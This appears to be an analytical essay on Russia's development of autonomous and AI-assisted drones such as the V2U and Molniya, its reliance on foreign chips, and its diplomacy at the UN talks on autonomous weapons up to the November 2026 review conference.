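The strongest evidence against Nadibaidze's forecast is a drone, the V2U. It is a crudely built loitering munition that carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and can fly 40 to 60 kilometres. Bondar concludes that it is probably a fully autonomous weapon and that Russia has used it in combat.

Her case rests partly on a change in the V2U's communications hardware. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator may have been able to communicate with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved or called off their strikes after launch, and Ukrainian forces had no control signal to jam.

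A drone without a modem isn't necessarily autonomous in its critical functions. A Shahed, for example, can fly without an operator, but it goes to coordinates that someone has chosen. The V2U carries a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, and reportedly uses the image-recognition program YOLOv5 to search for targets. This hardware and software would make little sense together if planners had already chosen the target, although a camera can also help a drone navigate without satellites.

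Reports of how the drones behave suggest autonomy, but they are weaker evidence than the versions without modems, which probably meet the definition of an autonomous weapons system. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But the drones from June and July still had modems, so a person may have had some part in the May attack. Bondar also thinks V2Us may recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings, which would let them fly as a group without radio, but she says she inferred this from images.

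It is uncertain how well V2U drones tell targets apart. The Institute for the Study of War reported that what appears to be the same drone could classify targets. Bondar writes that it picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and movement, without a deeper understanding of what they are. If she is right, it could easily confuse a military lorry with a civilian one. She adds that Russia has kept developing and using it despite civilian casualties. Even if the V2U has the autonomy that officials used to advertise, it is a poor match for their promises of precise weapons that spare civilians.

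### Simpler autonomy in larger numbers

Most of Russia's progress has been more modest. The Molniya, a strike drone made of foam and plywood, appeared at the front in May 2024. An operator selects and locks on to a target. If jamming then breaks the radio link, the drone follows the target's image and completes the attack. This autonomy is useful against jamming, but the Molniya is not an autonomous weapons system because a person still chooses the target.

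Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions. The first version cost about $300, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. Chemezov's industry was evidently still supplying Lancets three years after his offer, but the army was using far more Molniyas, a cheaper drone that originated outside the official arms industry.

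Russia now also makes its own versions of the Shahed, called Geran, with better navigation and protection against jamming. Bondar writes that some also have computer vision for targeting. Ukrainian specialists recovered a Jetson Orin computer from one Shahed-136, though a single recovery doesn't show how common the upgrade is. Nadibaidze's finding that these drones had no target-recognition software was sound for the first year of the war but no longer applies to all of them.

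Russian sources make broader claims. According to Sokolov, an unnamed figure in the defence industry told TASS in August 2025 that all new drones in the combat zone had automatic target locking and could guide themselves to a target "without operator participation". Even if this is true, a person may still pick the target first.

The Institute for the Study of War was more sceptical in June 2025. It found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale, and that both had turned to drones controlled by fibre-optic cable, which resist jamming without AI. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had worked on machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". The institute also cited reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of the drones with coloured wings per day, in groups of two to six, as a test. That would be a large number for a test, at 900 to 1,500 drones a month.

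Bondar was writing ten months later, but the two accounts also use different standards. The institute does not consider a drone fully AI-enabled if it needs a person to identify its target. Bondar counts simple homing as an AI function and considers it very important when it is cheap and widespread. Her launch figures are for the Molniya, not the V2U, and by the institute's stricter standard they are not evidence that Russia has fielded fully autonomous drones at scale.

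### Why some projects failed

Nadibaidze's forecast fits the state's more prestigious projects better. In 2021 Kronstadt, which makes the Orion drone, promised a heavy drone called the Grom that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller aircraft. Bondar found no public evidence that the company had fielded such a swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers she spoke to could not confirm its use. Wrecks of the Orion lacked the advanced computers that onboard AI typically requires. By August 2025 Kronstadt had lost a strategic investor, its subcontractors were suing it, and industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Bondar blames sanctions and bureaucracy, but also the company's dependence on state contracts and its habit of promising too much.

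Volunteers and civilian engineers first developed the Molniya in garages. They tested designs with soldiers at the front, and the state paid for mass production once the drone had proved effective. Andrei Belousov, who replaced Shoigu as defence minister, said he was fully satisfied with this decentralised way of making drones. The war had partly remedied one of the weaknesses identified in Nadibaidze's 2022 report, the lack of innovation outside the state. By this stage the army also seems to have cared more about results than prestige, since the Molniya is made of plywood.

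The Institute for the Study of War warned that the Kremlin was bringing volunteer groups under central control and bureaucracy could limit their freedom to experiment. Bondar is more impressed by how the state has used their work. In August 2024 the Ministry of Defence set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre that absorbed experienced volunteer units and sent instructors to the front to spread their methods. She considers training more decisive on the battlefield than hardware alone.

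### Dependence on foreign chips

Russia cannot yet build these drones without foreign parts. Bondar identified 705 drone parts relevant to AI in a Ukrainian military intelligence database of components from captured and destroyed Russian weapons. US-based companies made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total.

These figures count parts by maker rather than by seller. Western chips now reach Russia mainly through China and Hong Kong, and by 2024 India had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology. The processor count includes any chip that could in theory run AI software, so it overstates how many were doing so. Ukraine has a reason to draw attention to Western parts because it wants stricter export controls, but evidence from chips recovered from wrecks is harder to exaggerate than claims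 made in speeches.

The dependence extends to products that Russia markets as its own. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers presented what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. According to Sokolov, it runs on Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, all of them banned from export to Russia. The company's founder had admitted earlier that year that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". Russia hopes to master production of 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030, while leading AI developers already use 3-nanometre chips. Yet in November 2025 Putin called critical dependence on foreign AI systems "unacceptable". The gap between Russia's claims and its capability in technological sovereignty is at least as wide as when Nadibaidze made her forecast.

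Sanctions have held back Russian AI more than Russian drones because AI needs far more hardware. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of the best chips, which are expensive and hard to smuggle in such numbers. A drone needs one small computer of a kind sold worldwide for civilian use. Nadibaidze was right that sanctions and emigration would hurt Russian technology, but she seems to have expected them to affect weapons more directly than they did. In her 2024 article, which she completed before the Molniya reached the front, she still held that official rhetoric did not match Russian capabilities. For drones, her January 2022 judgement that Russia did not need cutting-edge AI to be an influential actor has held up better.

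## Russia at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Russian diplomats resisted new rules on autonomy in weapons while Russian engineers were giving drones more of it. The main talks about such rules have taken place in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons thought to cause unnecessary suffering or to hit civilians indiscriminately. In a 2022 article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, Nadibaidze argues that Russia's *great power identity* helps explain why its diplomats turned down almost every proposal. By this she means Russian leaders' view of their country as one of several leading powers entitled to equal treatment by the others.

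### How one state can stop the talks

The CCW's main text contains only general provisions. Its prohibitions are in five protocols, each on a type of weapon, and many governments would like a sixth on autonomous weapons. In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where diplomats, military officers, lawyers and technical specialists discuss the subject. Campaigners and academics also take part. The group can draft texts and make recommendations, but the member states (128 by 2026) decide what it may work on and what to do with the results.

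States in the CCW decide by consensus, which in UN practice means that nobody objects. A government can therefore block a proposal it dislikes without allies or a good argument. Agendas and working arrangements also need consensus, so one delegation can hold up a meeting before the discussion of weapons begins. Many other international bodies settle such disputes by majority vote, but the CCW can't.

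States in the GGE can reach agreement by consensus, as they did in 2019 when they adopted eleven guiding principles. But the need for consensus tends to produce texts vague enough for the most reluctant government to accept. In December 2021 the CCW's sixth review conference could only ask the group, once again, to consider "possible measures". About 30 states wanted a ban at the time, while Russia, the United States, India and Israel were among those calling new rules premature.

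### What Russian diplomats said

Nadibaidze analyses Russia's statements from 2014 to March 2022, using the available records of CCW meetings, Russia's written submissions and recordings of its delegates. She takes an interpretive approach, identifying recurring ideas and relating them to what Russian leaders say about their country's place in the world. She does not claim to have shown that identity caused the policy.

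Russia's position on new rules hardly changed. Its delegates opposed a treaty, a protocol, a political declaration and even a voluntary code of conduct. They mainly argued that the existing laws of war apply to every weapon and need no updating. They also said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and had no agreed definition. In 2017 Russia pointed to a "lack of working samples", and its delegates often spoke of "potential" or "so-called" autonomous weapons.

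In August 2021, Russian diplomats told the GGE that nobody could give valid examples of the problems autonomous weapons caused, because there was no proof that such weapons existed. Three months earlier, Shoigu had announced that combat robots were in production. The diplomats were probably closer to the truth, though they may have had a narrower idea of autonomy in mind than he did. Each claim suited its audience, since Shoigu's gave Russians a reason to be proud and the diplomats' implied that the UN had nothing to regulate. Nadibaidze found a similar inconsistency within the UN statements, where Russia wanted existing weapons with autonomous features left out of the discussion but cited them as examples of the technology's benefits.

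Russia agreed with everyone else that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but insisted that each state should decide how. In 2017 its delegates accepted that the phrase "meaningful human control" might be useful. By 2019 they were calling judgements about what was meaningful "purely subjective" and warning that the concept could serve narrow national interests. A 2021 paper added that "not only direct operation" of a machine could ensure effective control over it. Russia could use that wording to argue that even a V2U drone with no radio link is under human control, because people chose where and when to launch it.

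Russian delegates were consistently positive about autonomous weapons technology. They said it could spare civilians by reducing mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Officials in Moscow made a similar claim about strikes on Ukraine. The delegates also warned the group against hasty decisions that might hold back civilian robotics and AI.

### Identity or interest

Nadibaidze finds two principles of Russian foreign policy in these statements. The first is *multipolarity*, the idea that the world has several centres of power and none may dictate to the others. The second is equal participation, the idea that other great powers must treat Russia as an equal whose agreement they need. Russian delegates often speak of the equality of all states, but she reads this mainly as a demand for equality with the other great powers.

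Nadibaidze's best evidence is how often the Russian delegation complained of "politicisation". In 2018 it warned against dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to the preferences of one group of states. It said that humanitarian concerns could not be the only reason for a ban and had to be balanced with "legitimate defense interests". The head of the delegation, Vladimir Yermakov, had similarly accused some states of shaping the treaty banning cluster munitions to preserve their "one-sided military and technical advantages". The consensus rule also gives Russia a kind of recognition, as its veto in the UN Security Council does.

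Most analysts have a simpler explanation for Russia's stance, which is that the government wants autonomous weapons, its arms industry wants to build them, and both would prefer no restrictions. Nadibaidze accepts that these interests matter but thinks they don't fully explain the stance. If Russia is behind the United States and China in AI and cares only about relative power, it should welcome some limits on what its rivals may build.

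This reply is weaker than it looks, because a state that is behind may oppose limits because it hopes to catch up. A ban agreed before then could leave it permanently behind, particularly if the ban exempts weapons its rivals have already fielded. Yermakov's remark about one-sided advantages expresses this fear, so it supports the rival account at least as well as hers. Limits are also of little use to Russia unless it can check that others obey them. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone chose its own target, so a government that distrusts Washington would have good reason to doubt an American promise.

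Russia also lagged less in some areas than in others. It was relatively active in military robotics, and a country short of soldiers might gain more than most from machines that need few operators. It can therefore be rational for a weaker AI power to oppose a ban.

The identity argument is more convincing on Russia's refusal of voluntary measures. A code of conduct would barely have constrained the army. Other developers of military AI, including the United States, were willing to discuss non-binding texts, but Russia rejected even those. Suspicion of rules written by others fits this behaviour well, and would also explain why Russian delegates put so much effort into procedure. A purely strategic explanation is still possible, since a voluntary code can be the first step towards a treaty.

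Her reading is hard to test, because Russian officials talk about multipolarity and equal treatment on almost every subject. A diplomat who wanted only to protect an arms programme would probably use the same words.

### March 2022 and the ways round a veto

The GGE met in March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia objected to holding most of the session formally. Its delegation complained on the first day that European Union restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position", and on the second day it said it would block any questions of substance. The group spent its time on procedure, and the debate stalled.

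Nadibaidze sees the episode as further evidence that Russia's position would be difficult to change. A government preoccupied with equal status could be expected to complain about discrimination. But the complaint was also convenient for a government that had just started a war and expected other delegations to criticize it, so the session provides little evidence for one explanation over the other.

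One of Nadibaidze's two practical suggestions is that campaigners say less about human dignity and more about security risks: autonomous weapons might malfunction, be hacked, spread to other states, escalate a crisis or upset nuclear deterrence. Russian officials tend to suspect that humanitarian arguments hide someone's interests, but they like to see their country as a guarantor of global stability. If fear of being left behind matters more to them than identity, the security arguments may not help much, because a government can agree that these weapons are dangerous and still want its own.

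The other is a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated their treaties this way, and in 2017 states voted by majority at the UN General Assembly to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Nadibaidze did not expect Russia to join such a process, because it would lose its veto. But she thought a treaty could set new standards of acceptable behaviour and make autonomous weapons harder to produce, sell and use, even for states that stayed out.

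The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a mixed precedent. Russia never joined it and has used such mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. A ban that Russia doesn't join may shape opinion in much of the world but still lose the support of the countries that most fear a Russian attack.

In a 2023 article, Nadibaidze, Bode, Huelss and others explain the harm in waiting for governments to agree on rules. In the meantime, military practice keeps shaping what people regard as normal, as the AutoNorms project found. An operator who approves targets picked by software may come to count as sufficient human control, although no government argued for that standard in Geneva. Nadibaidze and her co-authors conclude that differences between China, Russia and the United States make agreement in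 the CCW unlikely, but they think regulation is still possible if a state or group of states leads a process elsewhere.

Practice does not always move norms in one direction, though. The maker of the Kargu-2 dropped the word "autonomous" from its advertising, which it would have had less reason to do if autonomous attack had already become normal. But it is difficult to debate a practice that manufacturers and armies deny.

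### Votes in New York

In 2023 the General Assembly also took up the subject. It decides by majority, so Russia could not block a resolution. The first resolution, in December, asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and Belarus, India and Mali voted with Russia. A year later, a resolution calling for consultations in New York passed by 166 to 3, and only Belarus and North Korea voted with Russia.

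These votes bear out Nadibaidze's remark in 2022 that Russia was becoming isolated. Russia opposed the resolutions even though they were not binding, just as it had opposed a code of conduct. In December 2025, a third resolution passed by 164 to 6, but this time Israel and the United States, the world's leading military power, joined Russia in voting against it.

### The review conference of November 2026

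António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026, and the CCW's seventh review conference that November was the obvious occasion. The GGE held its last session before the conference in early September. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours behind closed doors cutting the group's draft. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The investigation relies on three unnamed sources and documents seen by the Post, and NV's summary does not say which country asked for which cut. Removing the verification clause would suit Russia's long-standing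 view that each state should define human control.

The next dispute was about who could speak. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that supports a treaty, followed the talks closely. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) reports that two smaller CCW meetings ended the week before the conference without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day and in "a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole observer segment to stop if any member state complained of a breach. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had often used its speaking time to condemn the war. A Russian delegate accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion".

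Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference itself on its opening day, 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Much as in March 2022, Russia disputed procedure, complained about the European Union, and held up work on weapons until others gave way. Its complaint about politicisation dates from before 2022, and the fact that Russia still makes it gives some support to Nadibaidze's reading. Even so, Russia had a simpler reason to want the European Union quiet, which was to avoid hearing its war condemned.

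The conference eventually discussed autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and by the campaigners' count 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Russia again argued that existing law was sufficient, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also cited its 2024 paper to the GGE, which called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defence interests. Russian delegates had said the same thing in 2016.

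*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor on the last day to object or to propose minor amendments. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the night that followed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Supporters of a treaty kept weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States, and a "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the draft still mentioned negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the mention of negotiating an instrument and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

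The final text gives the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners called the mandate watered down. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

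Løvold is an advocate, and much of what he describes happened in closed meetings. But the Straits Times report, which comes from Reuters, also describes Russia as stalling, and the adopted wording matches his account of what Moscow wanted. Nadibaidze's main expectation, that Russia would keep opposing binding rules and use the consensus practice to do it, has held for more than four years. In 2022 Russia saw no reason for any new framework, but in 2026 it let the GGE start drafting one. Russia gave up little by doing so, because it can still veto the result.

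Nadibaidze did not foresee how much support Russia would have in opposing a treaty. The United States wanted voluntary norms instead, and it worked with Russia to weaken the texts of September and November. Its leaders do not share Russia's grievances about status, so a wish for military freedom is evidently enough to make a powerful state oppose binding rules. But the United States openly criticised Russia's conditions on observers. Identity therefore seems to explain Russia's procedural battles better than its opposition to a treaty, which it would probably have maintained anyway.

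Her suggestion about security arguments has hardly been tried. In November 2026 the Red Cross was still asking for "meaningful human control", the phrase Russia had dismissed as subjective, and the UN's human rights chief was calling for rules to protect human lives. There is more evidence for her expectation that campaigners would look beyond the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine and cluster munition bans. The agreement reached that week makes such a process harder to start, because governments reluctant to proceed without Russia and the United States can now wait for the GGE to finish in 2028.
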